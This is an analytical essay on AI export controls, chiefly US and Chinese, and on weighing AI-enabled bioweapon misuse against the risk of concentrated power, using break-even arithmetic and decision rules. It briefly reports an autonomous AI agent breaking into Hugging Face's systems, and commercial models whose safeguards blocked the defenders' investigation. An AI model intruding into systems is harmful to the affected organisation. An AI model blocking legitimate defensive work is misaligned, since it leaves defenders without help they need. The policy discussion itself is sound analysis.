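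The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on June 26, and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He also said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

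By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

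If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order could not have removed copies people had already downloaded. That is the main argument for keeping dangerous models closed. But the order also cut off Anthropic's foreign staff and all its customers within days of the launch, without a public explanation. A government that wanted to deny AI to its critics could use the same power. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argued for a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would reduce the danger of abuse as long as the courts and legislature that enforced it remained independent.

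Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal of American policy. The order showed that the government would restrict access over a suspected cyber risk much more readily than the Action Plan suggested. It did not directly contradict the plan's support for open models, since both models were closed.

### China's draft export controls

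Chinese developers have published many of the leading open models, and their government faces its own version of the trade-off. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both more openness and more security and control. Chinese policy has long demanded both, even when they conflict, though some observers took Xi's call for openness as a decision in favour of open models. That same month, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts were warning that tighter rules might be close.

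On October 16, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason, citing AI systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own. The controls would also protect valuable technology from foreign competitors.

According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the ministry's text, a model falls into the restricted category if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best on major public tests at the time of export. The computing threshold is ten times the European one. The ranking criterion covers efficient models that a size limit would miss, but a model could leave the category only because rivals overtook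 it.

Companies would need a licence to export a restricted model, but China's draft rules treat open releases leniently. They do not cover models already in the public domain. New open releases would need a licence, but according to Token Runner, the ministry lists them as eligible for automatic ones. The draft would ban some exports completely, including models trained on China's most sensitive national data. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions.

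Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives the government advance notice of what a company plans to publish, but it is not a licence.

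The draft would still let foreigners use restricted models through Chinese companies' websites, apps and programming interfaces. This would do little to stop misuse by people who can get around an online model's safeguards, though the provider could monitor and block such users. It would also keep foreign customers dependent on a service that a Chinese company, or the government through it, could later withdraw. If companies found licences hard to get and moved from open releases to online services, control over AI would become more concentrated even though access remained wide.

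### What the governments counted

| Assessment or measure | Misuse considered | Concentration considered | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, abusive images, foreign military use | Market power | Monitor without restricting |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | National security risks of leading models | Dependence on closed providers | Promote |
| EU AI Act | Weapons, cyberattacks and other systemic risks | Market reach and some government surveillance | Lighter duties unless the risk is systemic |
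| UK competition authority | Outside its review | Control of chips, data and distribution | Keep a mix of open and closed |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and manipulation | No separate chapter | Describe benefits and risks |
| US order, June 2026 | A suspected way around safeguards | None stated | Applied only to closed models |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Malicious software | None stated | Automatic licences possible for new releases |

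None of these governments published an estimate of how likely it was to abuse the control that a restriction would give it. Few officials would want to estimate the chance that their own leaders would attempt a coup. Without such estimates, official assessments tend to undercount the risk from concentrated control. NTIA's detailed treatment of weapons and markets is useful evidence about the effects of open models, but it can't show that abuse of concentrated control is the smaller danger.

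The assessments also depend on what other countries do. NTIA noted that an American restriction would achieve little if foreign developers published similar models. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers in the United States, China and one other country will each publish a dangerous model unless their government forbids it, and that each government has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 87.5%, and an American ban lowers it only to 75%. If China has already imposed a ban, an American ban lowers the chance from 75% to 50%, twice the reduction. China would remove most of this extra reduction if it granted licences to publish automatically.

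A ban by one country might also do little to concentrate control, because its companies could use foreign open models instead. But in July 2026, the research company Trivium China described Washington as moving to restrict Chinese open models in the United States. If the American government banned both domestic releases and Chinese models, law-abiding American companies would lose their alternatives to closed providers, while criminals could still download the Chinese models.

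## A worked comparison and the assumptions that reverse it

No government has published an estimate that weighs the two dangers against each other, but a rough one needs only two published figures. Righetti's headline results imply that AI would add 12,000 deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers, or 360,000 over thirty years. Davidson's guesses imply that AI would add 8 percentage points to the chance of a coup in the United States over the same period. The two have equal expected harm when

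0.08 × L = 360,000

where L is the average loss from a seizure of power, in death-equivalents. The break-even value of L is therefore 4.5 million. If a seizure of power would cost more than that, it has the higher expected harm on these figures, and if it would cost less, the epidemics do.

This comparison is only an illustration, because Righetti and Davidson measured different things and neither meant his figure for this purpose. It is useful because anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and see what changes.

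L is an average, so a few terrible cases can raise it a lot. If nine in ten seizures of power each cause a loss of 1 million death-equivalents and the tenth causes a loss of 50 million, the average is 5.9 million, which is above break-even. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson said the loss would depend on who took power. He thinks rule by ten people would be bad but clearly better than rule by one, because ten people hold more varied moral views and have to compromise, and because a sole ruler is more likely to be a psychopath.

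### Changing one input at a time

Few coups have killed millions of people, so most would reach the break-even loss only through lasting oppression. If a death takes away 50 years of life, a regime that does harm equal to 100,000 deaths a year takes away the equivalent of 5 million years of life annually, or about 1.5% of the value of a year for each of 340 million Americans. A harsher regime that took away a tenth of each year's value would do harm equal to 680,000 deaths a year. The table shows how long each regime would have to last to reach the break-even loss.

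| Case | Added deaths per year | Added chance of a coup | Break-even loss | Years at 100,000 a year | Years at 680,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12,000 | 8 points | 4.5 million | 45 | 7 |
| Medians of Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 8 points | 2.25 million | 23 | 3 |
| AI also helps discover viruses | 48,000 | 8 points | 18 million | 180 | 26 |
| Rough mean instead of median | 50,000 | 8 points | 19 million | 188 | 28 |
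| Righetti's upper bound | 305,000 | 8 points | 114 million | 1,140 | 168 |
| Smaller effect of AI on coups | 12,000 | 1 point | 36 million | 360 | 53 |

The figure for virus discovery comes from Righetti's summary, which gives 50,000 deaths a year in total. His detailed results give 52,000, which would raise the break-even loss to 19 million.

The upper bound of 305,000 also counts all deaths in the AI scenario, including those that would happen without AI, but subtracting the baseline of about 2,000 barely changes it. Righetti thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that the true figure exceeds this bound. Treating the bound as the expected number of deaths would greatly exaggerate the risk, because an expected value already averages over such extreme cases.

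The rough mean is a better starting point than Righetti's headline figures, which are medians. With the mean, the harsher regime would have to last about 28 years to match the expected harm of the epidemics. By the duration formula, that means a 3.6% chance of ending each year. Past autocracies have had about a 5% chance, and an American dictatorship with the same chance would do somewhat less expected harm than the epidemics. If AI cut that chance to 1% a year, the dictatorship would do more than three times as much expected harm as the epidemics. The ranking therefore reverses within a reasonable range of durations.

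Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty. With the reviewers' medians and Davidson's 8 points, the break-even loss is 2.25 million. With Righetti's upper bound and a 1-point increase in coups, it is 915 million, about 400 times as high and more than a tenth of the world's population.

### Where the estimates do not match

Righetti's model covers one method of attack, while Davidson's guess covers every way of using AI to seize power in the United States. Adding other kinds of misuse raises the break-even loss. For example, LEAP's experts expected more American cybercrime under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, and the difference amounts to about 2,700 death-equivalents a year. Including it would raise the break-even loss from 4.5 million to 5.5 million. Attacks by terrorist groups and states might add far more, but there is no comparable estimate for them.

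The geographical mismatch works in the other direction. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so they might suffer about 14,400 of the 360,000 deaths. Counting only harm to Americans would lower the break-even loss to 180,000 death-equivalents, which the milder regime would reach in less than two years. Counting seizures of power in other countries would also lower the break-even loss, halving it to 2.25 million if together they added as much expected harm as those in the United States. Davidson described a scenario in which the United States avoids a coup but China's leader uses similar AI to entrench his rule permanently.

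The calculation assumes that AI adds the same number of deaths every year from the start. That is doubtful, because the Active Site trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's threshold. If the added risk began only after ten years, the break-even loss would be 3 million. If better defences then removed that risk ten years later, the break-even loss would be 1.5 million. The timing of coups matters less, because Davidson's 10% covers the whole thirty years. But much of a long regime's harm would come after that period, and people who give less weight to later harm would set the break-even loss higher.

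The two dangers may also overlap, since an attack could lead to a seizure of power. Righetti's figures imply that AI would add about 0.27 epidemics over thirty years. If one in ten of these led to a seizure that Davidson's estimate does not include, the break-even loss would rise to 6.8 million. If three in ten did, attacks would cause as many additional seizures as AI-enabled coups, so misuse would have the higher expected harm however bad a seizure was. That rate seems very high given how few past attacks have led to dictatorship, and Davidson may already have included coups that follow an attack.

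### When a restriction is worth its risks

Let M be the number of deaths from misuse that a restriction on access would prevent, ΔP the amount by which it would raise the probability of a seizure of power, and K its other costs, such as delayed medical research, in death-equivalents. The restriction lowers expected harm overall if

M > ΔP × L + K

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses a similar test for security measures. A measure is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds its cost. The benefit is the consequences of a successful attack, multiplied by the attack's likelihood and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. For a restriction on AI, the largest downside to weigh against the benefit may be the added danger of concentrated abuse.

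The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed give a usable figure for the share of risk removed. Closed models, safeguards against misuse and DNA screening would together cut the yearly chance of a major epidemic by 68%, from the 1.25% they expected if AI greatly helped novices to 0.4%. Suppose that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, that these measures raise the chance of a seizure of power by 1 point over thirty years, that such a seizure costs 18 million death-equivalents, and that K is zero. The added danger is then 180,000 death-equivalents, or 6,000 a year, and the measures are worthwhile if the yearly chance of an epidemic without them is above

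6,000 / (2.5 million × 0.68) = 0.35%

Righetti estimates 0.15% without AI assistance and 1.05% with it. On these assumptions, the same measures would do net harm at the lower figure and net good at the higher one.

Because DNA screening doesn't give AI companies more power, a government could adopt it first and then ask how many further deaths closed models would prevent.

When people estimate such effects in words, most of their disagreement stays hidden. Hadshar and Davidson wrote in their Forethought note that a single Western project could reduce the spread of dangerous technology "by a little or a lot", and could increase the risks from concentrated power by either amount too. Suppose "a little" means preventing 5% of the 420,000 deaths over thirty years in Righetti's AI scenario, or adding 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a seizure of power, and "a lot" means ten times as much.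 If a seizure would be as bad as 10 million deaths, the project is worthwhile only if it reduces misuse a lot and increases the risk of a seizure a little. If a seizure would be as bad as 3 million deaths, the project is worthwhile unless it reduces misuse a little and increases the risk of a seizure a lot.

### Restrictions that only delay misuse

The experts' figures cover a single year, and the benefit may not last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that as hardware and algorithms improve, developers with small budgets may eventually build models with many of the dangerous abilities now found only in the leading companies' models. Where a harm depends on a model reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a biological protocol, restricting the leading models would then mainly delay the harm.

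*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biological abilities spread at a similar pace, a restriction might delay misuse by about six months. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.85 points prevents about 640,000 expected deaths if the reduction lasts thirty years, but only about 11,000 if it lasts six months. The next table shows, for each duration, how much the restriction could raise the chance of a seizure of power before it did more harm than good.

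| Loss from a seizure of power | Reduction lasts 30 years | Reduction lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | 14 points | 0.24 points |
| 18 million | 3.5 points | 0.06 points |
| 114 million | 0.6 points | 0.01 points |
| 1 billion | 0.06 points | 0.001 points |

A short restriction may also concentrate power only briefly, so it could still meet the much stricter limit. The restriction is harder to justify if the company or agency keeps its new powers after the dangerous ability has spread. Defenders could also use the six months to build protection that might last for years.

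But restrictions can delay defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Commey, the company first tried to investigate with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attacker's commands as part of an attack. It then finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own infrastructure. This is one incident, but it shows that a restriction can increase the harm from misuse as well as reduce it.

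### Commey's model of release policies

Commey's paper contains the published model closest to this comparison. It compares four policies for an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. It adds up each policy's benefits minus its harms over time, giving less weight to later years, and then subtracts a one-time loss. For open models, this loss is included because nobody can recall them. For controlled models, it can include political capture, in which someone takes over the system for political ends.

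While access is restricted, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take about 1.43 years, so restriction gives these attackers an advantage. Restriction can still be the better policy because it keeps the model from opportunistic attackers who would never find a substitute.

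In a simplified version, open release becomes better than control once attackers find substitutes at a rate above

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, and θ is the advantage control would have if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and a θ of 0.5, release is better if attackers take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With a θ of 0.8, they must take less than about nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly they find one, and if θ is zero or less, release is always better.

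Early access helps defenders only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In one of Commey's examples, on average, defenders need two years to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, so a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The next table shows how its share changed between the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

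| Input | Share of cases where control is best, lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Speed at which attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| One-time loss from controlled systems | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The model is useful for comparing delays to attackers and defenders, but of little use for assessing entrenchment. The one-time loss from controlled systems is zero in the baseline and at most 0.65 units in the main set of 2,048 runs, about the same as one year of opportunistic misuse in the baseline. The 35% annual discount rate is also very high for this purpose, because a harm that continued forever would count for less than three years' worth of it. A permanent dictatorship could therefore affect the ranking much more than the losses in those runs, unless its probability were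 tiny.

### Which inputs to study first

The loss from a seizure of power is probably the most uncertain input and the hardest to study, because it depends on regimes that have never existed. The number of people who would attempt a biological attack is also hard to study. Righetti's range for science graduates spans a factor of a hundred, and he expects research to narrow it less easily than his other inputs. Terrorists' choice of weapons changes in waves, so past rates of attack may be a poor guide to future ones, although COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Intelligence agencies may be best placed to improve this estimate.

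More laboratory trials would help, but perhaps less than their cost suggests. According to the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, even a fivefold benefit from AI would only about double the risk of an outbreak. Doubling the added deaths would double the break-even loss, while cutting Davidson's 8 points to 1 would raise it eightfold.

The most neglected input is ΔP, the effect of a particular restriction on the chance of a seizure of power. Forecasters could estimate it by giving the probability of a coup twice, once assuming the government closes the leading models and once assuming it does not. They could also say how their answers would change if courts had to approve each restriction or if several independent bodies kept access. These estimates would still be guesses, but critics could dispute each one separately.

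Commey lists six other quantities that nobody has measured well, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Companies could measure the last two from their own records. The list omits how likely political capture is and how much harm it would do, although the loss from controlled systems changed the ranking about as much as the attackers' speed did.

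Better evidence is most valuable when plausible values fall on both sides of a break-even point. If a seizure of power would cause harm of 18 million death-equivalents and a restriction prevents misuse for thirty years, the limit on ΔP is 3.5 percentage points. An official who is sure that ΔP is below 1 point can adopt the restriction without further research on coups. If the restriction delays misuse by only six months, the limit is 0.06 points, and the same official would need a much more precise estimate of ΔP before deciding.

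## Decision rules other than expected value

Officials can't apply the break-even test without estimating how much a restriction would raise the chance of a seizure of power. Some decision rules don't need that estimate, and others use probabilities differently. These rules can give opposite answers to the same question, as shown by an invented example with losses in millions of death-equivalents.

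| | Attack is easy | Seizing power is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to AI | 50 | 90 |
| Spread access to AI | 100 | 20 |

In the first column, AI makes mass attacks easy and seizures of power hard, and in the second the reverse is true. If q is the probability of the first case, the expected loss is 90 − 40q from restricting and 20 + 80q from spreading. These are equal when q is 70/120, or about 58%, and restricting has the lower expected loss when q is higher.

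Someone could instead minimise the worst loss or minimise regret, the difference between their loss and the smallest loss in the same column.

| Rule | Restricting | Spreading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if q is 50% | 70 | 60 | Spread |
| Expected loss if q is 70% | 62 | 76 | Restrict |
| Worst loss | 90 | 100 | Restrict |
| Greatest regret | 70 | 50 | Spread |

### Disputed probabilities and unstable averages

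In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) doubts that regulators can always say how likely each possible outcome is, even when they can list the outcomes. This is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer.

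Many economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, an official who restricts access to minimize expected loss acts as if q were above 58%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty.

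He accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range, which is sometimes enough. If q is between 60% and 80%, restricting has the lower expected loss throughout the range, so the official doesn't need a more exact figure. A range of 40% to 70% doesn't settle which option has the lower expected loss.

One old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about their probabilities. With two columns, q is 50% and spreading is better. But suppose an analyst splits "attack is easy" into biological attacks and cyberattacks, with the same losses for each. With three possibilities, q rises to two thirds and restricting is better, even though the analyst has no new evidence. Sunstein reasonably calls this principle arbitrary.

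A separate problem is that each loss in the table is an average, and averages can be unstable. The 90, for example, might stand for a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 810. If the chance of the larger loss were really 20%, the average would be 170, and restricting would be better only if q were above 75%. With a heavy-tailed distribution, it may be impossible to tell from the data which of two such averages is right, and under the conditions of Weitzman's dismal theorem the expected loss is infinite.

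### Tiny chances of vast losses

Huemer estimates that extinction would prevent about 100 trillion future lives. A one in a million chance of extinction is then as bad in expectation as 100 million deaths, the largest loss in the table. An expected-value calculation that includes future generations could therefore depend entirely on whether a policy changes the risk of extinction by one part in a million, a change nobody can measure.

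In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than a certain, modest one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse, even though the view sounds mistaken.

One argument uses a series of attractive trades. Suppose one policy is certain to save 1,000 lives. A second has a 99% chance of saving 10,000, and most people would prefer it. A third has about a 98% chance of saving 100,000, which looks better still. If each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, the probability falls to about one in a million after 1,375 trades. Someone who accepts every trade has given up a certain rescue for an almost certain failure. The number of lives soon exceeds any population that could exist, so the example is a test of principles, not a realistic case.

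Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects fails this kind of test in one of three ways. Under "reckless" theories, every trade is worth making. Under "timid" theories, at least one is not, so it is permissible to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, each trade is worth making but the last policy is not better than the first, which violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

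A common timid approach caps how good the world can be. Wilkinson objects that rankings then depend on remote events that no choice can affect. Near the cap, another million happy lives add very little value, so the value of saving them today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes reject a ranking of two options that they know they would accept if they learned more.

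Another decision rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But if officials ignored every risk below one in 100,000, they could approve a thousand AI releases that each added a one in a million risk of catastrophe, for a combined risk of about one in a thousand.

The case against fanaticism rests mainly on intuitions that are hard to give up. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderful, free lives. Hardly anyone would trade it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that there is a limit to how good a future can be.

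Badness doesn't seem to have a limit in the same way, since a world with ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Forethought points out that if good is limited and bad is not, a chance of more than about one in 10²² of the worst possible future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Limiting the value of good outcomes therefore doesn't remove fanaticism from a comparison between two dangers, because even a tiny chance of the most extreme imaginable dictatorship could outweigh both extinction and every ordinary attack.

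Officials can reject a bad estimate without settling this dispute. If an argument for restricting AI depends on a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, they can ask how anyone knows that the restriction wouldn't leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

### Avoiding the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. It is called "maximin" because it maximises the minimum. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends a version of the rule, gives an example in which option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is clearly the sensible choice.

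The philosopher John Rawls set out three conditions under which maximin is plausible: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner's example meets all three. The choice about AI may meet the first, but it does not meet the second, because restricting causes 70 million more death-equivalents than spreading if seizing power is easy, and that is a lot to give up. Both options also have a worst case that people can hardly accept.

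In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions. Under two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also recommend eliminating the worst cases, because they are bad enough or likely enough. Maximin adds to cost-benefit analysis only under the other two, when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail or nobody can assign probabilities.

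In his later essay, Sunstein says maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't cause very large losses. The loss table doesn't meet these conditions, because the worst cases are close, at 90 and 100, and spreading access has a much better best case, with a loss of 20 compared with 50 for restricting it. If spreading access led to a loss of a billion when attack is easy, maximin would be far more persuasive, but the case for restricting access would also be far stronger under almost any other rule.

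Economists have objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong where there really are no probabilities, because risk aversion is an attitude to known odds. His own, more practical objection is that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood might spend everything on eliminating the first one and have nothing left for a very bad but survivable danger with a 90% chance of occurring. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing large gains in health and income, which the loss table leaves out.

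### Avoiding regret

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, suggested minimax regret as a way to avoid some of maximin's pessimism. The rule counts only a policy's regret, which is the loss beyond what the better policy would lose in the same case. If attack is easy, restricting access loses 50 and spreading it loses 50 more, so spreading has a regret of 50 and restricting has none. If seizing power is easy, spreading has no regret and restricting has a regret of 70. The rule therefore favors spreading access, because its maximum regret is smaller.

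This seems a fairer way to judge an official, who can't be blamed for harm that no available policy would have prevented. But the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide surveillance system, with a loss of 10 if attack is easy and 150 if seizing power is easy. The smallest possible loss when attack is easy is now 10, so the greatest regret from spreading rises to 90. The greatest regret is still 70 for restricting and is 130 for surveillance, so the rule now favours restricting, although the losses from restricting and spreading haven't changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing extreme options.

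Savage himself lost confidence in such methods. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices used by statisticians who define probability by long-run frequency, and argues that careful study leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. On that view, the official should simply make the best estimate of q.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

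Someone who can assign probabilities to outcomes may still dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such people, risk-weighted expected utility, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Briggs (2015), in a review with the same title, explains that Buchak intends the theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, not just a description of how people choose.

The calculation starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome. Ordinary expected utility uses r(p) = p. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of something better counts for only 25%. If the two columns in the loss table are equally likely, the risk-weighted losses are

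restricting: 90 − 0.25 × 40 = 80

spreading: 100 − 0.25 × 80 = 80

This person is indifferent when q is 50% and restricts when it is higher, whereas someone who minimises expected loss switches at 58%. With r(p) = p³, the switching point is about 45%. As caution increases further, the switching point approaches zero, and the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

The theory is appealing partly because it seems to allow a common pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

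Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, object that the theory applies only when the description of each outcome leaves nothing important uncertain. A prize of $1 million does not meet this condition, because the winner's life could still go well or badly. Once outcomes are described fully enough, they argue, the theory struggles to produce the usual Allais preferences.

The same problem arises here. Suppose that when seizing power is easy, restricting has a nine in ten chance of losing 10 and a one in ten chance of losing 810. A cautious person should then apply the weights to those two outcomes instead of to their average of 90. Maximin is even more sensitive to this, since the worst loss from restricting would be 810, unless splitting the other averages revealed a larger one.

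### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The rule does not rank the options in the loss table, because humanity would survive the loss of 100 million people. It would apply if one of the options raised the risk of extinction or permanent global tyranny.

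Forethought argues against maxipok with an example that closely matches the choice between the two dangers. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Maxipok favours the world government. If V is the value of a future without it or an extinction, the change in expected value is

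0.01 × V − 0.05 × V = −0.04 × V

The first term is the gain from avoiding extinction, and the second is the cost of a worse future. The world government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1%.

A defender of maxipok can reply that nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or close to the best possible, so small permanent losses are rare. Forethought considers this implausible because a permanent dictator might do anything from maximising goodness to maximising suffering, and if different groups controlled different parts of space, some might use their share well and others badly.

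In the forum discussion *Against Maxipok*, one reader replied that maxipok can't be true or false because it is a heuristic, and that Bostrom himself called it "a rule of thumb". This is a fair defence of Bostrom, but it doesn't help an official decide whether the rule applies. Under maxipok, the weight given to concentrated abuse depends heavily on whether the resulting regime counts as an existential catastrophe. A tyranny just bad enough to qualify counts as much as extinction, while a slightly milder one counts for nothing, even if it lasts forever.

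### When both options risk ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a rule for actions that risk "ruin", meaning harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone. If an action has a suspected risk of ruin, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule excludes harms that stay local, which they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle. They don't apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, but they do apply it to genetically modified crops, because the altered genes can spread into wild plants.

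Their main argument is that an action with a small chance of ruin will probably cause ruin if it is repeated enough times. If the chance is one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is about 50% after 7,000 repetitions and 90% after 23,000. They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite, so any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite.

Neither argument is conclusive. If the risk halves with each repetition, the total never exceeds about one in 5,000, so a risk of ruin can be survivable if it declines quickly enough. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the harm from extinction is enormous but finite. A contributor to a 2015 discussion on Andrew Gelman's blog added that the benefits of a technology might also be unlimited, or at least very large.

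Taleb and colleagues answer the common objection that precaution would make people afraid to cross the road by pointing out that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. That distinction works for roads, but it doesn't help us choose between two policies that could each cause ruin. Publishing a model that helps people design plagues could have effects that spread everywhere and can't be reversed, and so could giving one group lasting control over the most capable AI. If both expected losses are infinite, comparing them can't show which policy is worse.

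Putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action doesn't help either, because the answer then depends on the starting point. The burden falls on those who want restrictions if companies normally publish their models, but on those who want to publish if models are normally kept closed. Sunstein made a broader version of this objection in *Precautions & nature*. He argued that regulation creates risks of its own, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulation and inaction, and "leads in no direction at all".

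Assigning probabilities can settle the matter, but it brings back the disputes the principle was supposed to avoid. Suppose each policy leaves the following risks, using invented numbers.

| | Extinction | Permanent world dictatorship | Total risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Spread access | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Someone who wants the lowest chance of ruin would spread access. But if extinction would mean losing 100 trillion lives and the dictatorship would be as bad as losing 10 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, the expected loss is 300 billion lives from restricting access and about a trillion from spreading it. The choice depends on how much worse one kind of ruin is than the other, and a precautionary rule includes no way to compare them.

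Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They warn that a specific intervention against a threat of ruin may create new systemic risks, and they prefer to remove the source of the threat or build barriers that stop harm from spreading. By that standard, Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system would be a poor solution, and the best would be not to build the dangerous model. A single government can't choose that outcome if other countries keep building such models.

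### Looking for a policy that works either way

Robust decision-making, a method associated with Robert Lempert and the research organisation RAND, uses computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures instead of trying to predict which one will happen (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with planning around a single best estimate. Analysts look for the conditions in which each strategy fails, then revise the strategy and test it again, so they put less emphasis on choosing between the original options.

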